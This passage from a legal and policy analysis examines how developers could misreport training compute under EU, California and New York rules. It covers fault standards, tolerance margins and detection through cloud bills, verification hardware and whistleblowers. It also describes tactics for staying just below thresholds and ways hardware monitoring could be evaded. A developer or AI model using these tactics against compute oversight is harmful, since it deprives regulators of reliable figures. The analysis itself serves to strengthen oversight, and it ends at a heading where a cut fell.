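Suppose an engineer mixes up two number formats, and a company records 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP for a training run that used 1.1 × 10^25. Whether an authority can punish the company depends on the fault standard, which is what the authority must prove about the company's care or knowledge. The table lists these standards from harshest to mildest.

| Standard | What the authority must prove | Is the company liable for the mix-up? | Example |
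|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The information was wrong or missing | Yes | New York's daily charge for false information in a disclosure statement |
| Negligence | The company didn't take reasonable care | Yes, if an ordinary check would have caught the error | EU AI Act |
| Knowledge | The company knew the information was false | No | New York's original RAISE Act, before its amendment |
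| Willfulness | The company also knew that its conduct was unlawful | No | Defense Production Act |

The company in this example was probably negligent, because it could have checked its figure in minutes with the architecture method, which would have given a total twice as high.

A company that knew its training run had exceeded 10^26 operations, but had never heard of a duty to report it, would have acted knowingly but not willfully, so it wouldn't face punishment under the Defense Production Act. California Corporations Code section 2207 is narrower still. It defines hiding material facts from a regulator as an intentional decision that the audit committee has not approved and that is meant to distort the apparent value of the company's shares. A company that hid its compute only to avoid safety duties wouldn't meet that definition.

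A company can't always defeat a knowledge standard by avoiding the facts. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly likely to be true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A developer might be treated the same way if it told its engineers to skip the second calculation because it feared the result.

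Under the EU's negligence standard, a lawyer's advice may be a weak defense. In *Schenker* (2013), freight forwarders had coordinated prices after a law firm advised them that this was legal. The Court of Justice held that the advice did not protect them from a competition fine, because the test was whether they could have been unaware that their conduct restricted competition. If the Court takes the same approach to the AI Act, a provider couldn't rely on a legal opinion that the compute used to generate discarded synthetic data doesn't count, because the Commission has published the opposite view.

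New York's penalty for false disclosure statements comes closest to strict liability, though the statements don't currently include compute. Under the N.Y. General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure*, the state's AI office can impose a daily charge for uncorrected false information even if the developer was not at fault. A developer that corrects an error promptly may pay little or nothing.

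### Honest statements and missing documents

California's SB 53 bans false statements but exempts any statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". *Transparency requirements*, in New York's General Business Law, makes the same exception to its own ban in almost the same words. A developer must meet both conditions. Good faith means that it believed the statement, and reasonableness means that a sensible developer could have believed it on the same evidence. An honest but careless statement therefore isn't protected, which puts the ban close to a negligence standard. Before it was amended, New York's law covered a wider range of statements but punished only knowing falsehoods, so the current ban is stricter on careless statements.

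The exception was a concession to the bill's opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists it among the changes that narrowed the bill, along with the lower maximum penalty and the removal of independent audits, which would have started in 2030. Removing the audits makes the exception harder to apply, because an auditor's report would have been good evidence of whether a developer's figure was reasonable at the time.

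The good-faith exception to the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk does not cover every consequence of an honest error in estimating compute. Suppose a large developer honestly records 9 × 10^25 operations for a run of 1.4 × 10^26 and so publishes neither a safety framework nor a transparency report. It has made no false statement about catastrophic risk, but it can still be penalized for failing to publish required documents. The legislature attached no fault standard or good-faith exception to that separate penalty. New York's penalty, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also lacks both.

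Courts could still protect the honest developer. Both states tie the amount of the penalty to the severity of the violation, and a judge could reasonably treat an honest miscount as minor. A court might also decide that the legislature didn't mean to punish blameless mistakes. But the developer would depend on the judge's discretion, while one that made a false statement about its safety could rely on the text of the exception.

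Critics also worry that a ban on false statements encourages developers to say nothing. In the comments on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, one reader argued that companies would avoid discussing catastrophic risk. Another pointed to the good-faith exception and guessed that the state would struggle to prove bad faith. The first reader replied that silence would be even safer. Another argument was that developers can't stay silent, because SB 53 requires them to publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments.

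That last argument is persuasive for risk assessments but not for compute, because a developer can leave its compute total out of every document SB 53 requires. The guess about proof may also be too favorable to developers, since in California the party relying on an exception generally has to prove that it applies. A cautious lawyer would probably advise against publishing the compute total.

### The 30% margin

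The European Commission lets a provider estimate its compute by any method, as long as the result is, "in the providers' best judgement", accurate within 30% of the reported figure. The provider should also document its assumptions, its method and the uncertainty. The Commission allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, for example before training is complete.

A provider that reports 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP is within the 30% margin if the true total is anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. The top of that range is above the EU threshold of 10^25, as it is for any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24.

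Because the margin is a percentage of the reported figure, not the true one, it allows larger overestimates than underestimates. A provider stays within the margin if it overstates its true total by up to 43% or understates it by up to 23%.

The AI Act classifies a model by the compute its provider actually used, so a provider that estimates low can't use the margin to raise the threshold to almost 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk from the moment its training compute passes 10^25, whatever its provider predicted. The margin affects only whether the provider was at fault for predicting wrongly.

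The duty to monitor compute during training also limits how long a provider can rely on a low prediction. If the logs on day 20 of a 60-day run indicate a total of 1.17 × 10^25 instead of the predicted 9.0 × 10^24, the provider has until day 34 to notify the Commission, although the model won't pass the threshold until day 52. Never checking the logs would be good evidence of negligence.

The duty may arise before training starts. The Commission thinks a provider may have to notify if it can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold, but has not said what percentage counts as reasonably likely. A provider that estimates 9.0 × 10^24, but records a 40% chance of exceeding 10^25 in its own notes, would have to consider whether 40% is enough.

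Read literally, the wording about best judgment could let a provider report less compute than it believes it used, as long as the reported figure is within 30% of what it believes is the true one. A provider that believes it used 4.0 × 10^25 might report 3.1 × 10^25 and claim to be within the margin, which would help it argue that its model is not among the most advanced. A provider that believes its total is 1.1 × 10^25 couldn't avoid notification by reporting 9.0 × 10^24, because it knows it has passed the threshold. The better reading is that an estimate is the provider's own best figure and that the margin covers the errors it doesn't know about. The Commission could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to its guidelines.

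The guidelines also apply the same 30% margin to forecasts and final totals, even though it makes little sense once training is over. By then the provider has its logs, and the remaining uncertainty should come mostly from items it can't measure, such as synthetic data bought from another company.

### Whether the margin would hold up in court

The guidelines don't bind the Court of Justice, and the Act contains no 30% margin, so the Court could decide that a careful provider should estimate more accurately than that.

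But the guidelines do largely bind the Commission. In *Dansk Rørindustri v Commission* (2005), a heating-pipe cartel case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules on how it will act. If it departs from them without good reason, it may breach the principles of equal treatment or legitimate expectations. A provider whose documented estimate was 20% too low could use this argument against a fine for negligence. The freight forwarders in *Schenker* had also relied on a decision by Austria's cartel court, but the Court of Justice held that this didn't protect them either, because national authorities have no power to declare that conduct complies with EU competition law. A provider that relied on the guidelines would have a stronger case, because the Commission both wrote them and enforces the Act.

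A company that claims a legitimate expectation normally needs precise assurances, but the Commission wrote that it will always have to assess each case individually. The Commission can also amend or withdraw the guidelines, although this shouldn't harm a provider that relied on them earlier. If the Court ruled more strictly in another case, providers could no longer safely rely on the margin for later estimates.

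A legislature can provide firmer protection by writing it into the statute. California's franchise law, part of the Corporations Code, removes liability for anything a company does in good faith in line with the regulator's written interpretation, even if a court later finds that interpretation invalid. SB 53 has no such provision, and California has issued no detailed rules for developers to follow when counting compute.

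### Tolerance, good faith and credit on the fine

The 30% margin is a numerical tolerance. It differs from a good-faith defense, which depends on what the developer believed and how careful it was, and from credit for following a code of practice, which only reduces a fine, after the Commission has found a breach.

A provider can have any of these protections without the others. If a provider underestimates its compute by half because a data supplier gave it false information that it had no reason to doubt, its figure is far outside the 30% tolerance, but it probably wasn't negligent. A provider that deliberately understates its total by 10% to get below the threshold is within the tolerance but has acted in bad faith. One that follows the code but makes a careless error has no defense, though it may pay a smaller penalty.

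The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI covers transparency, copyright and safety. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission must take commitments in a code into account when it sets a fine. In its guidelines, the Commission wrote more cautiously that it "may" treat commitments a provider has implemented as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances. A provider that signed the code but ignored it would therefore gain little. Neither text specifies how large the reduction in a fine would be.

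The code's connection to compute is also weak. A provider can use it to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55, which cover documentation and safety, but not with the duty to notify in Article 52. A provider that followed the code perfectly but never notified the Commission would still have breached Article 52. If it had done all the safety work required of notified providers, however, it would have a good argument for a smaller fine, because its failure to notify would have put the public at less risk.

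Following the code may also reduce scrutiny. The Commission will focus on whether providers that follow the code keep their commitments, and it warns that other providers may receive more requests for information. This benefits honest firms, but a provider that wanted to conceal a model could also sign the code to reduce scrutiny.

### Overreporting and low assumptions

The best argument for protecting honest estimates is that careful firms would otherwise have reason to notify the Commission unnecessarily. A provider whose true total is 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, might notify just to be safe if it was unsure of its estimate. It would then take on risk assessments and incident reporting that the Act didn't intend for it. It could argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, but it would bear the burden of proof, and making the argument wouldn't suspend its duties.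 The guidelines' section on notification doesn't describe a way to withdraw a notice if training ends below the threshold.

Firms might also stop writing down their doubts. An engineer's note that the total "could be as high as 1.2 × 10^25" is useful to the firm's planners, but it would be the most damaging document in an investigation. If the law punished every error, or if investigators treated every recorded doubt as proof that the firm knew its report was wrong, lawyers would tell engineers to record a single number. Regulators would then know less about how reliable the figures were.

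The argument against protection is that uncertainty lets a firm choose its estimate. Suppose a provider plans to run 5,000 H100 chips for 60 days at 40% utilization, which comes to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. It believes running time and utilization could each turn out 10% lower or higher. If it uses the low end of both, 54 days and 36%, its estimate falls to 8.3 × 10^24, and it doesn't notify. Each assumption is plausible on its own, and the original estimate is only 23% above the new one, so the provider can claim to be within the margin.

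The two low inputs are much less plausible together than separately. If each had a one in ten chance of being that low, and the two were unrelated, the chance of both would be one in a hundred. A third low assumption, that only 4,500 chips would be working on average, would reduce the estimate to 7.5 × 10^24. The original figure would then be 37% higher than the estimate, which is outside the margin. The tolerance therefore limits how much a provider can understate its figure, but a provider close to the threshold doesn't need to understate it by much.

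Both arguments are sound, so a safe harbor should protect a provider for being uncertain but not for choosing the lowest estimate. The Commission's requirement to document uncertainty helps, but the provider in this example could still document the two low assumptions and give a respectable reason for each.

### How tax and securities law treat honest errors

US tax law imposes a penalty of 20% of the unpaid amount on some underpayments caused by carelessness or large errors. Under section 6664(c) of the tax code, the penalty generally doesn't apply if the taxpayer had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. Under Treasury regulations, the most important factor is the taxpayer's effort to work out the right amount, and an isolated arithmetic error is generally consistent with good faith.

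In *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court held that taxpayers can use professional advice as a defense if the adviser was competent, they gave the adviser full and accurate information, and they genuinely relied on the advice. Courts are stricter about missed deadlines. In *United States v. Boyle* (1985), the Supreme Court refused to excuse an executor whose lawyer had forgotten to file a tax return, because anyone can check a filing date. By analogy, a developer might be excused for relying on a specialist's count of its training operations, but not for leaving the filing deadline to somebody else.

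Tax law requires companies to keep records where they have the most freedom to choose their own numbers. A multinational company sets the prices at which its subsidiaries trade with each other, and it can use those prices to move profits to low-tax countries. A company whose prices turn out to be badly wrong can avoid a penalty only if it chose and applied its pricing method reasonably, had documents showing this when it filed its return, and gave them to the tax authority within 30 days of a request.

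In tax law, a taxpayer who shows reasonable cause for an underpayment avoids the penalty but still owes the tax. A safe harbor for compute reporting could likewise spare a developer the fine for an honest misestimate while still holding it to the duties that its actual training compute triggers.

Securities law is more lenient. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies from private lawsuits over forecasts that prove wrong. It applies if the company labels the statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could change the result, or if the person suing can't prove that the company actually knew the forecast was false. General warnings that could apply to any company usually aren't enough. The safe harbor doesn't cover statements of present or past fact, and it doesn't apply to government enforcement. It also creates no duty to update a forecast.

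Only an estimate made before training resembles a forecast, since the total for a finished run is a fact about the past. Congress was lenient partly because it wanted companies to give investors forecasts that they could otherwise keep private. That reason mostly doesn't apply in the EU, where the Commission can demand a compute figure and fine a provider that withholds it. The tax model therefore fits the EU better. In California, developers can keep their compute totals private, so something like the securities model might encourage more of them to publish.

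### Four ways to tighten the protection

A legislature or regulator could make protection depend on records the developer created when it made the estimate, so that it couldn't invent a justification after an investigation began. The Commission already expects such records, but SB 53 doesn't require them. SB 53 makes developers keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years, and these wouldn't normally include a compute calculation. A determined company can still write misleading records from the start, so investigators would learn more by comparing them with documents the company wrote for another purpose. If it told its board to expect 42% utilization and used 35% in its compute estimate a week later, it would have to explain the difference.

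Requiring a central estimate with a range would deal more directly with low assumptions. A central estimate is one the provider thinks is as likely to be too low as too high. The provider with 5,000 chips would have to report 1.03 × 10^25 as its central figure and could give 8.3 × 10^24 only as the low end of the range. The Commission currently asks for one figure to two significant digits, which suggests more precision than a 30% margin supports. With that margin, a report of 2.3 × 10^25 could mean anything from 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25.

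Regulators could also compare a provider's central estimates with the final totals. If the estimates were honest, about half would be too low. If the errors are unrelated, the chance of eight in a row being too low is one in 256. A provider that trains one large model a year would have only three estimates after three years, and the chance of all three being too low is one in eight, which would not prove misreporting.

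A duty to correct would remove the benefit of an error once the developer discovers it. New York's daily charge does this for the disclosure statement, which developers must also renew whenever there is a material change. Similarly, an EU provider whose estimate was below the threshold must notify the Commission once it learns that the model meets it. A provider that has already notified has no equally clear duty to correct its figure, unless the Commission has accepted its argument that the model should be exempt from the extra duties. But a company can avoid discovering its errors by not looking for them. Requiring developers to recalculate from the actual logs at the end of training would largely solve this with little extra work.

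The most protective rule would require a notice whenever any part of the provider's range reaches the threshold. With a margin of 30%, that would cover every estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24. A provider that could narrow its margin to 10% would only have to notify above 9.1 × 10^24, which would encourage better measurement. But providers would also have an incentive to understate their uncertainty. One with an estimate of 9.0 × 10^24 and a real margin of 30% could avoid notifying by claiming a margin of 10%. Regulators would need the final totals to detect this.

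The main drawback is that some providers would submit notices for models that never reach the threshold. This would be a serious objection if a notice triggered the full set of duties, but a short notice that only recorded the range would burden a provider very little. The EU would probably have to amend the Act to require one, because Article 52 applies only when a model meets the threshold or the provider knows that it will. In the meantime, providers could voluntarily send their ranges and assumptions to the AI Office, which encourages informal contact during training. If a model later crossed the threshold, the Commission would find it hard to argue that the provider had hidden anything.

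## How likely misreporting is to be discovered

An authority would probably miss a developer that understated its training compute by a fifth to stay just below a threshold, unless an employee reported it. A tenfold understatement would be much harder to hide, because outside estimates, cloud bills and the model's performance could all point to it. There are no past compute cases on record from which to calculate the odds. The best evidence comes from what each source of information can show and from studies of how taxpayers and factories behaved when authorities relied on the figures they reported.

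### Suspicion, evidence and proof

A false figure brings no penalty until an authority has suspected it, obtained evidence of the true total and proved that the developer was at fault. The detection probability is therefore the product of three chances:

p = s × e × f.

Here s is the chance that the authority becomes suspicious, e is the chance that it then gets the evidence, and f is the chance that it can then prove fault and impose a penalty. If s is 60%, e is 70% and f is 60%, p is about 25%, so the developer escapes a penalty about three times in four even though each step is more likely than not to succeed.

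Those percentages are illustrative, and the real ones would depend on the size of the understatement. Suppose two EU providers each record 9 × 10^24 FLOP and file nothing, but one actually used 1.1 × 10^25 and the other 9 × 10^25. For the first provider, s might be 5%, because hardly anything visible from outside would reveal the difference. Its true total is 22% above its estimate, which is within the European Commission's 30% margin. The Commission would therefore need a document showing that the provider knew its estimate was too low, so f might be 30%. With e at 70%, p is about 1%. For the second provider, s might be 70% and f 90%, which makes p about 44% with e still at 70%.

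Improving the weakest step raises p the most. For the first provider, raising s from 5% to 10% would double p, while guaranteeing access to the evidence would raise it by less than half. Access is probably the Commission's strongest step, since it can fine a provider for refusing an Article 91 request. California's attorney general may have more trouble getting evidence, since OpenAI had produced little in response to his subpoena by mid-November.

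Misreporting becomes more likely to be discovered over time. If the chance of suspicion is 5% each year, it reaches 23% over five years, and the first provider's p rises to almost 5%. This assumes that each year brings a new chance of suspicion, such as an employee leaving or a new investigation, but a model that doesn't look odd in its first year may not look odd in its fifth either.

The table shows how small an understatement each source of suspicion could reveal.

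| Source | Could it tell 0.9 from 1.1 times a threshold? | Could it reveal a tenfold understatement? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside estimate from published details | No | Usually, if the details are true |
| The model's capabilities | No | Sometimes, but an efficient model can look the same |
| Cloud bills | Only with measured utilization | Yes, if they cover all the chips |
| Employees who have seen the logs | Yes | Yes |
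| Companies that build on the model | No | Rarely |
| Alerts from the EU's scientific panel | Only with inside information | Probably |

### What outsiders can estimate

Epoch AI maintains the best-known public database of training compute. It estimates compute from a model's size and training data where it can, and otherwise from the hardware. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three grades of confidence, each with a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. An estimate of 10^25 FLOP could mean:

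- 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25, if Epoch grades it "Confident";
- 10^24 to 10^26, if "Likely";
- 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26, if "Speculative".

Even the narrowest range extends well above and below the EU threshold. Many "Confident" estimates are probably more precise than this, because Epoch also uses that grade when a developer has published the total or all the inputs. But that precision comes from the developer's own figures, so Epoch would record a false published total unless something else made it look wrong.

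When a developer publishes too little information about a model's training, Epoch AI may infer its compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve for each benchmark to the scores of models whose compute is known, then uses the curves to estimate the new model's compute. Epoch tested the method by removing models with known totals from the data and estimating their compute. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the true total was 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator relying on that estimate would have wrongly suspected Alibaba of crossing the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

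Epoch's list from around mid-2025 has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that Epoch thinks are below that threshold but can't rule out. Developers of models like those 22 could most easily get away with reporting a false figure. Developers of the largest models would find it harder to claim that theirs fall below the threshold, because everyone already assumes they are above it.

Capabilities have also become a worse guide to compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many useful tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). It did so because of better reasoning training after the main run, which Epoch thinks can replace roughly nine tenths of that run's compute without reducing performance. Epoch doesn't use benchmarks to estimate the compute of reasoning models,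 which now include most leading models.

A developer whose model seems too capable for its reported compute can therefore say that its methods are efficient, which will often be true. This explanation helps less in the EU, where the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities alone.

### Cloud bills and chip records

A cloud company knows which chips a customer rented and for how long, because it bills for them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that regulators should use these records to check developers' reports. Customers would find the records difficult or impossible to alter, and the total compute rented gives an upper bound on the compute used in any one training run, even if the cloud company doesn't know what the customer was doing.

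The bound's usefulness depends on utilization. Suppose a bill shows 5,000 H100 chips for 60 days. At peak speed they could have performed 2.6 × 10^25 operations, but Epoch AI puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30–50%, which gives a range from 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25. A regulator could tell from the bill that a report of 10^24 was false, but not whether the run crossed 10^25. It would need measured utilization to determine that, and Heim and colleagues found that some cloud companies already collect this data.

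A bill also covers far more than the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that final runs took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. If a regulator knew only that a developer had used 5 × 10^25 operations on research and development in a year, those shares would put its final runs at between 4.8 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 operations in total. This estimate is rough because the shares measure spending, not operations, and chips tend to be less busy during experiments. The EU's total can also include synthetic data generation, which Denain and Wu count outside the final run.

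Software can help separate training from other work. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that recognized AI workloads with 95% accuracy from data on how the chips behaved. They warn that a 5% error rate may be too high when a classification could lead to a report to a regulator. They also note that the tests didn't involve customers trying to disguise their work.

The records may also be incomplete. A developer could split a run among several cloud companies, each of which would see only part of it. Some of the largest developers train in their own data centers, where the only billing records are internal. Knowing who owns the chips doesn't show who is using them, because owners rent them out. SpaceX, for example, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI.

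*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes audits that would address some of these problems. Twice a year, cloud companies would report the total FLOP each large customer had used, supported by bills and utilization data. They would also share information, as banks do to detect fraud, so that customers couldn't hide their usage by splitting work between companies. Avellar and Grunewald designed the audits for US export controls and rate them as moderately effective, but nobody uses them yet. Where a cloud company can't measure utilization, it would assume a standard value, so the total would again be too rough to decide a close case.

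In the EU, the Commission can't use Article 91 to get these records from a cloud company that only rents out chips, because the article covers requests to the model's provider. The Commission can ask the provider for its cloud bills, and a provider that altered them would risk the cloud company's copy later revealing the change.

Physical inspections can fail too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men smuggled servers to China and then showed inspectors non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. Faking a data center to misreport a compute estimate would take a lot of effort, but the case is a reason to compare records from several companies instead of trusting one visit.

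### Complaints and expert alerts

Companies that build products on a model know its price, speed and documentation, which hint at the model's size but give almost no indication of how many tokens its developer trained it on. Their complaints are more likely to concern poor documentation than compute, and the Commission's complaint form for them doesn't cover a missing notice. A complaint could still lead the AI Office to ask questions that reveal the total training compute. Under the European Commission's procedural rules, a company whose complaint led to a case may comment before the Commission closes it, which makes it harder for the Commission to drop the case quietly.

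Any person or company can also report suspected breaches to the AI Office if they fall within its exclusive powers, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. These breaches might include a missing notice, and a competitor that had tried to hire the same engineers or rent the same chips could have useful evidence. But the same report also shows how much the EU depends on companies' own announcements. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post.

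The EU's scientific panel can send the Commission a formal alert if it has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. Its experts can combine benchmark results, hardware estimates and industry knowledge better than most officials. But they can't search a company's files, so an alert about compute would normally be based on the same uncertain estimates everyone else uses. An alert would help most when a model was obviously far above the threshold and the AI Office hadn't noticed or hadn't acted.

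### Proposals for independent verification

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the EU, US and UK approaches and finds no independent technical mechanism for verifying a developer's total training compute.

Much of the work on systems for verifying reports of training compute goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). In its proposed design, AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to check that the run described in the transcript would have produced the snapshots. Governments would also track chip sales, so that a developer couldn't train on chips the inspectors didn't know about.

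Inspectors would need to check only a sample of chips. If a developer had used a tenth of its chips for a hidden run, inspectors who examined 30 at random would have a 96% chance of picking at least one used in the run. The system could then establish the run's total compute. But Shavit identified unsolved problems with the design, including how to secure the transcript check against a developer that forged its records, and the possibility that hundreds of thousands of chips already in use lacked the necessary security features.

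Later work has made progress on parts of the problem:

- *Counting on the chip.* Ansari reports that Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but the counters are for debugging and a determined owner could interfere with them. Secure counters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough.
- *Recording network traffic.* *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, as evidence of what the chips did. It leaves aside the problem of finding clusters that the owner hasn't declared.
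- *Repeating parts of the training.* *OVIG* (2026) proposes spot checks that compare the corrections made to a model during training, allowing for small numerical differences between machines. Mathematical proofs of the whole run would be stronger, but they remain too costly for routine use on large models.
- *Measuring electric current.* Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of a chip's current while it was idle, training or answering queries. A program that had learned the pattern of permitted work detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary queries, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

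Kimpson's method detects that training is happening but does not measure how many operations it takes. It would be most useful against a company that claimed its chips were only serving customers. It can also fail without warning if the chips' owner secretly trains a model while the inspectors are recording what permitted work looks like.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think governments could eventually combine six largely independent verification methods, three based on hardware and three on people. The hardware methods will probably remain possible to evade until much more research is done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that advances in distributed training may let developers combine small clusters for large runs, in which case inspectors could no longer ignore the small ones.

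Most of these proposals are meant for rival countries that might use spies and hackers to cheat. A regulator dealing with a company in its own jurisdiction can manage with less, since it can demand documents and punish the company for forging them. But even a perfect counter wouldn't produce the legal total, because it would include the recomputation and failed experiments that the EU excludes. Somebody would still have to decide which operations count.

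### Whether employees would report it

An engineer who has seen the training logs can tell whether a run used 1.1 × 10^25 or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and may also have heard why the company reported the lower figure. Employees can therefore give a regulator reason to suspect misreporting, evidence of it, and proof of fault. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs ready to use, unlike most verification hardware. They are unsure how well the programs would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to the company.

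The chance that an insider reports a false figure depends heavily on how many people know about it. If 20 people know and each has an independent 3% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 46%. If only five know, it is 14%. Similarly, Kleven, Kreiner and Saez argue in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (2016) that large firms find it hard to cheat on taxes because any one of many employees can expose them. But a false compute figure is easier to hide than a false payroll. Many engineers will know how many chips a run used, but only a few people may know what total the company's lawyers relied on. In California, where developers file no total, an engineer may not realize that the company has claimed to be below the threshold.

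California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from silencing or retaliating against certain employees. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) explains that the law protects an employee who reports a concern if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities endanger the public. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

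The protection has gaps that matter for misreported compute. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would often leave out the engineer who runs the cluster and the accountant who pays for it. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or outside researchers. It applies only to frontier developers, so an employee of a company that denied being one might have to prove the true compute total to qualify. An older law, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, fills much of these gaps by protecting any employee who reasonably suspects a violation of state or federal law and reports it to a government agency.

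The AI Office has a whistleblower tool, which 高 describes as a secure and confidential channel for people who work with AI providers. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act. But many of the engineers who could report a false EU figure work in California. An engineer there who told the AI Office about a missing notice would be reporting a breach of European law to a European authority, and neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 seems to cover that.

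The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, might not protect workers who expose false compute figures. It would protect AI workers who report security flaws, serious dangers or violations of federal law, and let those fired for reporting recover twice their lost pay. Since no federal law requires developers to report compute, the bill would clearly cover a false figure only if the company had given it to a federal agency or used it to hide a danger.

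An employee also has to be willing to take the risk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the two sides disagree about why. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

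Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

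The dispute didn't concern training compute, and the public evidence doesn't show which account is right. It may still affect whether others report misconduct. Even on OpenAI's account, employees have seen colleagues lose their jobs over sensitive information, and a compute total is usually sensitive. The researchers feared that communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement. But all three signed a public letter, so at least some people in these companies will speak even when doing so hurts them. METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI, so SB 53's protection for reports might not cover what Korbak told it. An engineer with evidence of a false compute figure would be safer reporting it to the attorney general.

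### Evidence from tax and pollution

Some of the best evidence on misreporting comes from a Danish tax experiment described in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven et al., 2011). The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of a sample of more than 40,000 people. People had left out only about 0.3% of the income that employers, banks or other third parties also reported, but around 40% of the income that nobody else reported. The next year, employees who were sent letters warning of a possible audit declared more of the income that only they reported, while their income with third-party reports barely changed.

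Training compute is currently like self-reported income, in that no third party reports it. The Danish results suggest that regular reports from cloud companies would deter false figures better than a somewhat higher risk of inspection. But an employer reports the same number that the worker should declare, whereas a cloud company would report chip-hours, which the authority would have to convert into training compute as the law defines it. A developer that owned its data centers would have no third party to report its usage. The Danish experiment also could measure only the evasion that auditors found.

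Third parties can be dishonest too, as Duflo and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The experiment covered 473 factories. For about half, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some measurements repeated. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate work.

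Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the true share was 59%. Many of their readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

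From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire auditors without financial conflicts of interest, but those auditors may still want to keep the developer as a customer. Repeating the measurement would also be harder than in Gujarat, where an inspector could return to a chimney a week later. A training run happens only once, so a later check depends on the logs the developer kept.

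Developers may also respond to a threshold by staying just below it. In Spain, a special tax unit more closely monitors companies with annual revenue above €6 million. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found unusually many companies reporting revenue slightly below that amount. The effect was stronger in industries whose transactions left more of a paper trail, which suggests companies feared close monitoring most when there were records to check.

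A developer near a compute threshold has a stronger motive than these companies, because crossing it brings new duties as well as closer attention. But the Spanish method needs thousands of companies, and only a few dozen models may be near a threshold. A cluster of models just below 10^25 FLOP wouldn't prove that anyone had lied, because some developers would have lawfully stopped training early. The Commission currently can't look for such a cluster, since providers below the threshold don't send it their estimates.

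## Whether expected sanctions exceed the gains from underreporting

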